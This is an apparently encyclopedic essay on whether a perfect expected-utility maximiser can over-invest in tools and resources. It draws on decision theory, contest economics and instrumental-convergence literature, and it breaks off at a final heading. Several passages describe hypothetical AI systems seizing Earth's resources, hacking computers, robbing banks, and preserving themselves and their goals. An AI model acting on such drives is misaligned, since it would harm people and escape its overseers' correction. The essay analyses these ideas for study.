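# Whether an ideal expected-utility maximiser can over-invest in instrumental capacity

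## Means, ends and the question of when to stop preparing

An agent with a goal can work on it directly, or first acquire tools, knowledge, money and computing power that would help it pursue the goal better later. A student, for example, can start earning now or train for a better-paid job. Decision theorists and AI researchers have asked when such preparation should stop, and whether an agent that reasons perfectly could do too much of it.

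Contributors to internet forums have illustrated the problem with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine, familiar since 2003, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine can turn its resources into paperclips or use them to develop more efficient ways of gathering resources. Improvements in gathering compound, so developing them leads to more paperclips in the long run, and the machine chooses to do that. It then faces the same choice with more resources, and the same reasoning gives the same answer. It keeps improving its gathering and never makes a paperclip, so it achieves no more of its goal than if it had switched itself off at the start.

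Most people think that no competent maximiser would over-invest in instrumental capacity, and that any machine which did must be badly built. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, because the first is about what perfect reasoning permits and the second is about what we can infer from odd behaviour. Both rest on a few ideas from decision theory.

### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. For the paperclip maximiser, that number is the count of paperclips. Agents rarely know what an action will lead to, so decision theorists compare actions by their *expected utility*, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.

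Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and has two days before its factory closes. It can produce on both days and make 200 for certain, or it can spend the first day on an upgrade to which it assigns a 60% chance of working. If the upgrade works, the machine makes 400 paperclips on the second day; if it fails, the machine makes the usual 100. The expected utility of upgrading is 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 100 = 280, which is more than 200, so the machine upgrades. There is a 40% chance that it ends up with 100 paperclips when it could have had 200. In that case the upgrade was a waste *ex post*, judged by how things turned out, but still the right decision *ex ante*, judged by the probabilities the machine assigned when it chose.

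An *ideal maximiser* is an agent with coherent preferences and probabilities that always takes the option with the highest expected utility and computes without using time or resources. Coherence means, roughly, that the agent's preferences do not contradict one another and its probabilities obey the rules of probability. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro concludes that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else risk losses that bring it no compensating benefit.

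Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious. He argues that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet as a matter of policy, loses little by having some incoherent probabilities and saves the effort of correcting them. This caution seems right, so coherence is part of the definition of an ideal maximiser and can't be assumed in an agent just because it is capable.

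Computing that uses no time or resources is even less realistic. AIXI is a theoretical agent that, by definition, finds the best strategy for whatever objective it is given. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that an actual agent of that design would compute for ever and never act, because the definition leaves out constraints of time and space. Such an agent would also never stop preparing. Any agent that someone could build is a *bounded agent*, which has limited computation, memory or time for thought and must act on rough estimates. A bounded agent can still be a maximiser of a sort. Under the definition in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, the agent need only prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips, and that expectation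 may be wrong.

### What preparation costs

An *end* is what an agent values for its own sake, and a *means* is what it values only because it helps bring about the end. Many writers call these terminal and instrumental goals. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful. According to the same page, instrumental goals in a well-functioning mind last only as long as they are useful. Bostrom illustrates this with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it now has less need.

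*Instrumental capacity* is the stock of tools, resources, knowledge and computing power that raises what an agent can later achieve. Adding to this stock uses resources the agent could have spent on its end, and the *opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative it gives up. For the machine in the factory, the opportunity cost of the upgrade is the 100 paperclips it would have made on the first day. The *marginal return* is the gain in expected utility from one more unit of investment, here 280 − 200 = 80 paperclips. This return depends heavily on how likely the machine thinks the upgrade is to work. If it put the chance below one in three, the marginal return would be negative and it would do better to start producing at once.

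Time spent thinking also has an opportunity cost. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *With the future of the world in your hands, think for 6.77*, describes a model in which an agent can improve its chance of winning a prize by thinking for longer, but the prize money earns no market return until the agent wins it. In the model, the best time to stop depends on how fast the agent learns and how fast the market grows. It does not depend on the size of the prize, because a larger prize increases the gain from thinking and the loss from delay in the same proportion.

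How much preparation is worthwhile also depends on the *horizon*, the period over which outcomes count for the agent. Suppose the first upgrade has worked and the machine now makes 400 paperclips a day. A further upgrade, certain to succeed, would stop production for a day and add 100 paperclips a day from then on. If the factory closes in two days, upgrading would be foolish, since it would yield 500 paperclips instead of 800. With five days left, both plans yield 2,000. With six, upgrading yields 2,500 and not upgrading yields 2,400. If the factory never closes and another such upgrade is always available, each one eventually makes up for the output lost in installing it, so the paperclip puzzle arises again.

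*Discounting* means giving outcomes less weight the later they come. If a paperclip made tomorrow counts for half as much as one made today, then in the original two-day choice, producing on both days is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and upgrading is worth 140, so the machine produces. Some of the forum writers proposed discounting as a cure for endless delay, while others objected that it changes what the agent values in order to get the desired answer.

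### Different ends, similar means

The idea that machines might put excessive effort into means is older than the paperclip example. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues more generally that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve and protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

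Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it sets out to get more of both, if need be by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also has reason to improve its efficiency early. It has to discover and install a better search algorithm only once, and the benefit lasts for the rest of its working life, so the sooner it does this, the more it gains. This is a sound argument for preparing early, but the same reasoning leads the paperclip maximiser astray if it applies it afresh every day.

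Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. For example, two agents with unrelated final goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi and counting grains of sand, could both use a bigger computer.

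The discussion so far concerns which means agents will seek, but not how much of them they will seek. An agent may also not seek a means at all, even if it would be useful. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, remarks that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for that agent to stop and develop advanced technology on the way, since this would delay the delivery. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing that agents will pursue power does not show that they will pursue it to any particular degree. Most people, for example, pursue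 money to some extent, but very few rob banks for it. The degree is what matters, he argues, for those who fear that AI systems will disempower humanity.

Bostrom writes that an agent must weigh the benefits of a technology against the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with what the agent already has. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or easily turn them into useful infrastructure, may often find that investing in more is not worthwhile. He argues for unlimited acquisition in one case, that of a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with self-replicating probes that let it expand into space with very little investment. He also allows that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources for ever to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Each further check would bring a minute benefit, but the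 agent would keep checking so long as no other action had higher expected utility. Convergence alone therefore does not determine how much an agent acquires, which depends on the effort and resources required and on the agent's alternatives in each case.

### Two claims about over-investment

An agent *over-invests* in capacity when it puts more into it than some stated standard calls for. The term means little without that standard, because the right amount for the agent's own purposes may be too much for its designer's.

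The *impossibility claim* is that an ideal maximiser cannot over-invest by its own ex ante standard. Capacity has value for such an agent only through the end it serves, and the agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it will not acquire more capacity when using the same resources directly on the end promises more. Omohundro's related principle of "resource balance" holds that a rational system equalises the marginal contributions of its parts to expected utility. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues from the agent's design that a paperclip maximiser needs no separate desire for resources, just as an air traveller needs no separate desire to buy plane tickets. It acquires resources whenever doing so is part of the plan that it expects to yield the most paperclips. Giving it a separate desire for resources could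 even do harm, because it might then keep them instead of using them to make paperclips.

The *diagnosis claim* is that persistent over-investment shows an agent to be bounded, learned or misspecified. A *learned agent* is one whose behaviour was shaped by training and may track whatever accompanied reward during training. A *misspecified agent* has a reward or utility function that differs from the goal its designer intended. According to Arbital, a pure paperclip maximiser would work out what each piece of information was worth in paperclips, whereas natural selection gave humans a drive to find things out whether or not the knowledge serves anything else. On the diagnosis claim, an agent that keeps accumulating tools it will never use has probably acquired a similar drive, or has miscalculated, or is faithfully pursuing a goal that its designer got wrong.

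The impossibility claim does not establish the diagnosis claim. It implies that an agent which over-invests by its own ex ante standard is not an ideal maximiser, but an outsider sees only the investment and has to guess the standard. A misspecified agent may also be an ideal maximiser that invests perfectly for the wrong end. Conversely, someone could reject the impossibility claim for a few peculiar situations and still think that over-investment in ordinary life nearly always indicates a flaw.

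The paperclip puzzle, posed by forum writers, gives a reason to doubt the impossibility claim, because an agent might choose what looks best at every step and still never start pursuing its end. Gallow proves that whenever two acts in a one-off decision differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the one more rational and infinitely many make the other more rational. This is a reason to doubt the diagnosis claim, because an agent that seems to prepare far too much may simply want something the observer has not thought of.

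## What "over-investment" can mean

People who suspect an agent of preparing too much usually do so because it spends most of its time on tools and money and very little on its goal. This naive standard, the share of effort that goes into means, is easy to apply, but it doesn't establish whether the share is too large.

Suppose a machine has 11 days to make paperclips. It starts out making 100 a day and can spend any day upgrading itself instead. If each day of upgrading adds 5 paperclips to the daily output, the machine shouldn't upgrade at all, since even one day of it would reduce the total from 1,100 to 1,050. If each day adds 100, the best plan is to upgrade for five days and produce for six, which yields 3,600. If each day doubles the output, the machine should upgrade for nine or ten days. For machines with the same goal, the same deadline and equally good reasoning, the best share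 of time to spend upgrading can therefore be zero, just under half or more than four fifths, depending only on the returns to upgrading.

The share also depends on what the observer counts as a means. A paperclip maximiser values bending wire only because it makes paperclips, so strictly speaking even production is a means. An observer who counts it as one could put the share close to 100% for any agent.

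### Five standards

An investment can be too large only in comparison with a smaller one that would have been better, and there are several views of what "better" means here. An agent over-invests

- by its own ex ante standard, if a smaller investment had higher expected utility according to the agent's own probabilities;
- under the true probabilities, if a smaller investment had higher expected utility according to the actual chances of each outcome;
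- ex post, if a smaller investment would have turned out better;
- by another party's standard, if a smaller investment would have served the goal of someone else, such as the agent's designer, better;
- by a group's standard, if the members of a group could all have done better by jointly investing less.

The impossibility claim concerns only the agent's own ex ante standard. The argument for it works as long as the agent has a best option, or several tied for best. The paperclip puzzle is troublesome because every plan seems to have a better alternative. By each of the other four standards, an ideal maximiser can over-invest even in ordinary situations.

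### Idle capacity that pays for itself

The *newsvendor model*, from operations research, shows how much the ex ante and ex post standards can differ. A newsvendor must decide in the morning how many papers to buy, without knowing how many customers will come, and cannot sell leftover papers the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth studied a version of the problem in 1888, calculating how much cash a bank should keep to meet random withdrawals. The same mathematics applies to a machine that has to build capacity before it knows how much it will need.

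Suppose demand is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 units. Each unit of capacity costs 1, whether or not the machine uses it, and each unit of demand the machine serves earns 10. The machine should add capacity as long as the next unit earns more on average than it costs. The 50th unit is used only if demand reaches 50, which has a 50% chance, so it earns 5 on average. The 90th unit has a 10% chance of being used, so it earns 1 on average, which equals its cost. Any further unit would earn less than it costs, so the best capacity is 90. In general, the best capacity is the level that demand has a (price − cost) / price chance of staying below, which here is (10 − 1) / 10 = 9/10.

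With a capacity of 90, the machine has some idle capacity 90% of the time, and 40.5 units are idle on average. It serves 49.5 units on average, which earns 495, and has 405 left after paying 90 for its capacity. A capacity of 50 would leave it with less, 375 − 50 = 325, because it would serve only 37.5 units on average. That capacity might look more sensible because it matches the average demand and leaves only 12.5 units idle on average.

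The larger capacity does better because turning away a customer loses a profit of 9, while an idle unit wastes only 1. A machine that knew demand in advance would build exactly enough and make 450 on average. A machine with 90 units makes 45 less than this on average, and 40.5 of that is the cost of idle units. A machine with 50 units makes 125 less, and 112.5 of that is lost profit from customers it turned away.

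So an ideal maximiser in this position over-invests ex post nine times out of ten. If it faced the same choice every day for years, an observer would find a persistent excess of idle units even though the machine was choosing correctly. How often capacity stands idle depends mainly on the profit margin. If a unit cost 9 instead of 1, the best capacity would be 10, and some of it would stand idle only 10% of the time. The naive standard doesn't identify over-investment here either. All of the machine's spending goes on capacity, so the share spent on means is 100% whether it builds 50 units, which is too few, or 90, or 500, which is far too many.

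*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves nobody 99 times out of 100, but the expected number of lives saved is ten. The essay defends the gamble by considering what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random, each person has a 0.1% chance of survival under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble. The essay adds that a loss is no less of a loss because the gamble was right. That seems the correct attitude to the ex post standard. How things turned out matters, but it is a poor test of whether the agent chose well.

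Real decision-makers do over-invest by the ex ante standard. The newsvendor problem makes this easy to measure, because an experimenter who sets the prices and the distribution of demand can calculate the best order. People tend to order too close to the average demand. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) compared the orders of three language models with those of human subjects. When margins were low and the best order was 75 units, the human subjects ordered 134 on average, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, ordered 175. When margins were high and the best order was 225, the human average was 177 and GPT-4 ordered 182. Both over-invested in the low-margin case and under-invested in the high-margin case. In the high-margin case, an order of 177 would look more prudent than an order of 225 to an observer who looked only at unsold stock, because it leaves less unsold, but it earns less on average.

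### Wrong probabilities and other people's goals

The machine in the example had the right probabilities. If demand varied only between 0 and 50, the best capacity would be 45. A machine that built 90 because it expected demand of up to 100 would be left with 160 on average instead of 202.5. Judged by the true probabilities, it would have over-invested without making any error of reasoning. This standard is harder to apply outside textbook cases, because it isn't always clear that true probabilities exist. *On expected utility, part 2* gives the example of someone who wonders whether deer will trample their garden while they are out for a walk. People can be better or worse at estimating such a chance, but there may be no single correct figure for it, whereas an urn has a definite proportion of red balls.

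A machine with perfect information may also have a utility function that omits something its designer cares about. Suppose it omits damage that costs the designer 4 per unit of capacity. The designer's full cost per unit is then 5, and the best capacity for the designer is 50. The machine still builds 90, which is optimal under its own utility function but is over-investment by the designer's standard, because it leaves the designer with 45 on average instead of 125.

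### Two ideal agents and one prize

The examples so far involve a single agent with no competitors. When several agents compete for the same thing, each can have true beliefs and sound goals and invest exactly the right amount given what the others do, yet together they can still waste most of its value.

Economists study this under the name *contests*. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón defines a contest by its contenders, the efforts or investments they can make, their costs, the prize, and a function that gives each contender's chance of winning from everyone's efforts. His examples include lawsuits, wars, lobbying and advertising by political parties. In the best-known version, which Gordon Tullock introduced, a contender's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so if one agent spends *x* and the other *y*, the first wins with probability *x* / (*x* + *y*).

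Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each of two ideal agents that care only about money. The first agent's expected gain is 100*x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*. One more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by 100*y* / (*x* + *y*)², so it should spend until this equals 1, the cost of the extra unit. The agents are in the same position, so they spend the same amount, and the condition becomes 100 / (4*x*) = 1. Each agent therefore spends 25, has an even chance of winning, and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. If one agent spent 20 while the other stayed at 25, its expected gain would fall to 24.4. If it spent 30, its expected gain would fall to 24.5. Both agents spending 25 is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

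Together, the agents have spent half the prize's value competing for it. If they had tossed a coin instead, each would have had the same chance of winning and an expected gain of 50. Both know this, but without a way to bind themselves, each does best by spending 25. If they agreed to spend only 1 each, either could break the agreement by spending 9, which would raise its chance of winning to 90% and its expected gain from 49 to 81. This assumes that each agent treats the other's spending as fixed. Two exact copies that knew they would make the same choice might reason that they would each get 50 by spending nothing, and decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

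The waste grows with the number of contenders. Corchón's formulas imply that *n* identical agents together spend (*n* − 1) / *n* of the prize. With ten contenders and a prize of 100, each spends 9 and expects a net gain of 1, so together they spend 90. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that the share of the prize used up in this contest does not depend on the prize's size.

The number of contenders depends in turn on what else the agents could do with their time. Corchón considers agents that can either enter the contest or do productive work. If the work pays 4, agents enter until the contest pays no better, which happens when five have entered. Each spends 16 and expects a net gain of 4. Together they end up with 20, the same as they would have earned by working, so the prize of 100 adds nothing to their joint wealth, even though each agent compared the contest with its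 best alternative and made no mistake.

Ideal agents can together spend more than a prize is worth on a given occasion, but not on average, because an agent that expected to lose money would stay out. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* distinguishes the average spending that agents' strategies imply from the spending that actually results. The difference matters when the highest spender is certain to win. No fixed amount is then safe, because a rival who anticipated it could spend slightly more, so the agents have to randomise. With two agents and a prize of 100, each picks an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If one agent does this, spending *x* gives the other an *x*% chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is zero whatever it spends. Together they spend exactly 100 on average, but more than that in half of all cases. With very many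 contenders, total spending still exceeds the value of the prize in about 44% of cases.

Many real contests consist of a series of battles, such as a lawsuit with repeated appeals or a struggle between two companies to set a technical standard. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, asked how much of the prize two contenders use up over such a series. Their model covers, for example, a best-of-three contest with a prize of 100 and Tullock's rule in each battle. If the agents win one battle each, the third is the simple contest above, in which both spend 25 and expect to gain 25. An agent that has won the first battle therefore has 75 at stake in the second, since it will get 100 if it wins and can expect 25 if it loses. The agent that is behind has only 25 at stake. The leader spends about 14 in this battle and the other agent about 5. In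 the first battle, each spends about 16. Expected total spending is about 64, which is more than the 50 spent in a single battle but much less than the prize.

The low spending in the second battle is an instance of what economists call the *discouragement effect*. An agent that falls behind has less reason to try, so the leader can relax too. Deng and colleagues prove that total spending is always less than the value of the prize in any contest that can end after a finite number of battles. In a tug-of-war, where an agent wins by getting a certain number of victories ahead, total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however large the required lead. But if the winner has to win many battles in a row, a single defeat wipes out the leader's progress, so the agent that is behind always has a reason to continue. As the required run gets longer, total spending approaches the full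 value of the prize. Deng and colleagues show that this happens when the leader still has enough reason to pursue victory and its opponent still has a good enough chance of overtaking it. They connect this with the "Red Queen effect" in technology and evolution, where competitors have to keep improving just to hold their position. If that connection is right, ideal agents would waste the most on capacity in fields where no advantage lasts.

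Whether spending is excessive also depends on whose interests count. Identical agents would all gain if someone abolished the contest between them, but this need not be true of agents that differ. If one agent values the prize at 300 and its rival at 100, the first spends about 56, wins three times out of four and expects to gain 169, compared with 150 from a coin toss. The rival's expected gain falls from 50 to about 6, so the two together still lose. The contest may also affect people outside it. Corchón points out that someone concerned with social welfare would simply stop many fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidise a research contest because the contenders' efforts produce something useful. Spending on research may therefore be too high for the contenders' own good but too low for everyone else's.

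### Knowledge that enriches one person

Knowledge is a form of instrumental capacity, and its value to one agent can be very different from its value to a group. Economists traditionally held that private inventors do too little research because they capture only part of the benefit of what they discover. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, identified an opposing incentive, which is that someone who learns a fact before others can profit by trading with them, even if the fact is of no use to society.

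His example is a community in which corn is the only good. Everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year there is a 60% chance that conditions will be good and everyone will have 200 units. Otherwise, conditions will be bad and everyone will have 80. Nobody can store corn or grow more of it, but people can trade claims on next year's corn. Some claims deliver corn only if the year is good, and others only if it is bad. Since they all have the same corn, tastes and beliefs, they have no reason to trade.

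Now suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. This person's claim on 80 units in a bad year is now worthless, but other people don't know that and will still pay the equivalent of 40 units of present corn for it. At the going price, this buys a claim on another 133 units in a good year, giving the informed person 333 units instead of 200. If the secret is that the year will be bad, a similar trade leaves the person with 200 units instead of 80. Hirshleifer measures utility as the sum of the logarithms of the corn a person consumes in each of the two years. Before learning which kind of year it will be, someone who is about to receive the secret has an expected utility of 10.210, compared with 9.537 for someone who is not. The difference equals the gain from having 40% more corn in both years.

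If everyone learned the same fact at the same time, nobody would buy the worthless claims. Prices would adjust at once, everyone would keep the corn they started with, and expected utility would stay at 9.537. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though any one member would pay a great deal for it. An ideal maximiser would buy the forecast whenever it cost less than the expected gain from trading on it, but the resources used to produce it would be a pure loss to the community.

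Information has some social value once people can use it in production. In a second version of the example, everyone can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more next year, but has to choose in advance whether the extra corn will arrive in a good year or a bad one. A public forecast lets everyone choose correctly, but someone with a private forecast of a good year should still choose the extra corn that arrives only in a bad year, because other people will pay 1.25 units of present corn for a claim on it, compared with 0.75 for the other kind. That person can end up with 337.5 units next year, compared with only 202.5 if the forecast is public. The private incentive to acquire information is still much larger than the social benefit.

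Disagreement can make matters worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner convinced that his horse will win might expect to make $90 from betting on it. That isn't enough to pay for the race, but several equally confident owners could share the cost and all expect a profit. Each acts sensibly by his own probabilities, but they can't all be right, so this case combines a failure by the group's standard with some members' mistaken beliefs. The corn example shows the group's failure more clearly because nobody in it has to be wrong about the odds.

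Hirshleifer concludes that people generally over-invest in information when they can only exchange goods. When they can also produce goods, "there may or may not be private overinvestment", because the gain from better decisions may exceed the cost of the information. He mentions Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. Whitney was the first to know about his machine, so he might have made money by speculating on the price of cotton or cotton land. But such profits have no fixed relation to the value of an invention, and could be much more or much less than an inventor needs as an incentive. An ideal maximiser may therefore invest too little or too much by a group's standard.

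The table gives the verdict for each standard, with the naive one added at the end.

| Standard | Can an ideal maximiser over-invest by it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own expected utility, ex ante | No, provided that some option is best | It would never build 100 units if it expected more from 90 |
| Expected utility under the true probabilities | Yes, if its own probabilities are wrong | It builds 90 units, but demand never exceeds 50 |
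| The outcome, ex post | Yes, and often | It builds 90 units, and some stand idle 90% of the time |
| Another party's goal | Yes, if the goals differ | It builds 90 units when 50 would be best for its designer |
| What a group could jointly achieve | Yes, even if all members have correct beliefs | Two agents each spend 25 to compete for a prize of 100 |
| Share of effort spent on means | The share alone cannot show it | The best share ranges from zero to over four fifths, depending on the returns |

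## The case that an ideal maximiser invests exactly enough

An ideal maximiser cannot over-invest in capacity by its own ex ante standard, because if a plan with less investment had higher expected utility by its own probabilities, it would have chosen that plan. The same argument, applied to plans with more investment, proves that it cannot under-invest.

A proof this short may seem too easy, and it doesn't explain what makes the agent stop. An example helps with both.

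### The marginal condition

Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make as many boxes of paperclips as possible can use a workshop for 100 hours. Without tools it makes one box an hour. Each hour it spends making tools raises its rate by a twentieth of a box per hour for the rest of the time. If it spends the first *k* hours making tools and the rest making paperclips, it makes (100 − *k*)(1 + *k*/20) boxes.

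| Hours on tools | Boxes per hour afterwards | Total boxes | Gain from another hour on tools | Cost of another hour on tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 160 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 3 | 180 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 4 | 160 | 2 | 4 |
| 80 | 5 | 100 | 1 | 5 |

At the start, another hour on tools adds a twentieth of a box to each of about 100 remaining hours, which makes 5 boxes, and costs the single box the machine could have made in that hour. As toolmaking goes on, the gain falls, because fewer hours remain in which to use the tools. The cost rises, because each hour away from production now wastes better tools. The two are equal at 40 hours, and that is where the machine should stop. (The gains and costs in the table are exact for very short stretches of time and nearly right for a whole hour.)

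This is the *marginal condition*: an agent should add to its capacity until the gain from a little more equals what it gives up. The marginal return, which is the difference between the two, starts at 4 boxes an hour and reaches zero at 40 hours. A machine that stops at 20 hours does as badly as one that stops at 60, since both make 160 boxes, although only the second seems obsessed with tools. Small errors in either direction matter little, since stopping ten hours early or late loses 5 boxes out of 180.

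The marginal condition applies in this simple form only when the agent can invest in small amounts and the returns diminish. If even the first hour spent on tools loses more boxes than it adds, the machine should make no tools. Investments that are useless until finished raise a different difficulty. Suppose the machine could instead build a press, which takes 30 hours and then triples its rate. A machine that considered only the next hour would never begin, because an hour's work on an unfinished press produces nothing. Yet building the press leaves 70 hours at three boxes an hour, or 210 boxes, compared with 100 for a machine that starts producing at once.

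An ideal maximiser therefore has to compare whole plans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, defines instrumental value in a similar way, by comparing two policies that begin with different actions and then follow the same rule. One opening action is better than the other if its policy has higher expected utility in a specified model of the environment, with the costs of both actions included. This ranks only the two policies and does not prove that either is the best available. If the rule is to produce boxes from then on, starting with an hour on the press yields 99 boxes, while starting with an hour of production yields 100. If the rule is to finish the press and then produce, starting with the press yields 210 boxes, while starting with production yields 208.

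### Balancing the parts of an agent

A real agent has many things to invest in, and Omohundro's resource balance principle extends the marginal condition to all of them. Drawing on John von Neumann's work in microeconomics, he had argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) that self-improving systems will come to allocate their physical and computational resources by one universal principle. If one part of a system would contribute more to expected utility than the others when given a little more of some resource, the system gains by moving some of the resource to that part. It can keep gaining until all the marginal contributions are equal. Omohundro applies the principle to the division of computation among processes, hardware among sense organs, storage among memories and effort among mathematical theorems.

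In the workshop, a machine that planned only 20 hours of toolmaking could gain 4 boxes and lose 2 by moving an hour from production to tools. At 40 hours, it can gain nothing by moving more time, because an hour is worth 3 boxes in either use. An extra hour would also be worth 3 boxes, since a machine with 101 hours can make 183 boxes instead of 180. In effect, this sets the rate at which the machine should trade boxes for time, so it should give up 2 boxes for an extra hour but not 4.

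An ideal maximiser gives preparation no special status. Tools, computers and knowledge compete for resources with everything else the agent could do, and the agent stops investing in them once their expected contribution falls below what the same resources would contribute elsewhere. A reserve that usually stands idle can still be worth keeping if its expected contribution is high enough.

Omohundro also predicts that agents that start out far from ideal will become more rational as they acquire more resources. He argues that any irrationality in a system is an opportunity for it to improve. If he is right, over-investment should shrink as agents become more capable. But this requires that an agent can recognise its irrationality and wants to remove it, and neither follows from the principle itself.

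### How the end limits the means

The workshop machine could work out its whole plan in a line of algebra, but an agent whose plan has thousands of steps might spend so long on one step that it forgets what the step was for. People seldom do this with their own plans. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. He has noticed that they confuse means and ends mainly when they discuss the distinction in the abstract.

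Yudkowsky develops the point in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. He is answering an objection to the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The objection is that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents that want resources in order to make paperclips, so all the agents that prove competent in the real world will be ones that want resources for their own sake.

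He begins with the chain of subgoals that a paperclip maximiser might adopt. To make paperclips, it has to gain control of matter. To do that, it has to explore the universe, and to explore, it has to build interstellar probes. Many steps further down the chain, it is laying rails for a cart that carries titanium, and a few steps below that, it is moving a lever upwards.

The subgoal "get matter under my control" could mean getting matter whether or not the agent can make paperclips from it afterwards, or getting matter in a way that still allows the agent to make paperclips. Sealing all the iron on a planet in a vault that nobody can ever open would achieve only the first. Yudkowsky claims that the maximiser adopts only the second. In his notation, the unconditional subgoal is *W*₁′, and the agent instead pursues *W*₁, a subset of the ways of achieving *W*₁′ in which the expected number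 of paperclips is high. The same qualification applies all the way down the chain. The agent explores in ways that don't interfere with controlling the matter it finds or turning it into paperclips, and it builds probes in ways that don't interfere with exploring.

An efficient planner can still lay rails without thinking much about paperclips or what the titanium is for, provided it chooses only among options with local effects. If its options included building a separate superintelligence that wanted only to lay rails, it would have to check the distant consequences before choosing.

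Yudkowsky then considers how much work all this checking takes. Any agent that can build an interstellar probe must already coordinate a vast number of small plans so that none ruins another. A hoarder has to do this too, because it needs the same probes, titanium and rails. The two agents differ only in their final goals, and most of the thinking goes into much lower-level problems, such as how to build a factory. Wanting the resources for their own sake would therefore save the hoarder very little thinking.

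He compares this with chess. A good chess program searches for the move that gives it the best chance of winning, and it will give up the queen if that helps. Programmers have not found that the most efficient way to play is to combine separate agents, one always trying to protect the queen and another always trying to control the centre.

Finally, he supposes for the sake of argument that checking every plan against a complicated goal takes 5% more computation. An agent that delegates work to other agents should still have them do this checking. If the same computing power could run either 100 helpers that check their plans or 105 that hoard whatever they acquire, the 100 would be far more useful, because the 105 would never hand anything over. So no agent that maximises paperclips would choose to build a helper that maximises its own resources.

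The distinction between *W*₁ and *W*₁′ is the strongest part of this argument, and for an ideal maximiser it is decisive. Such an agent judges every subgoal by its effect on the end, so it has no reason to pursue one further than it helps. The claims about how much computation this takes matter only for agents with limited computing power, and they are less well supported. The 5% is a supposition, and the chess comparison only partly supports Yudkowsky, since programs that cannot search to the end of a game have traditionally scored positions partly by counting pieces, which are only a means to winning. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent may lack the computing power to notice subtle consequences. But he thinks the difference between acquiring resources to use them and acquiring them regardless of use is not subtle, and that an agent with no more computing power than a human brain, an amount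 he considers trivial, could detect it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a LessWrong essay, disputes the conclusion that serving a distant end is only a slight burden. It concedes that a paperclip maximiser could do science and gather computing power without valuing either for its own sake. But the maximiser would also have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changed, and resist modifications that would make its motives more adaptive, all while competing with agents that pursued capability directly. The essay argues that agents which value intelligence itself would tend to win, so which agents survive remains an open question even if the burden is slight.

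The essay does not estimate how large the penalty would be. Even a large penalty would not refute the impossibility claim, because an agent can lose to a hoarder without over-investing. If a maximiser needs more capacity to survive among hoarders, the extra capacity serves its end and belongs in its best plan. The objection is stronger against the idea that capable real-world agents will resemble the ideal one.

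### Plates, counters and other people's cakes

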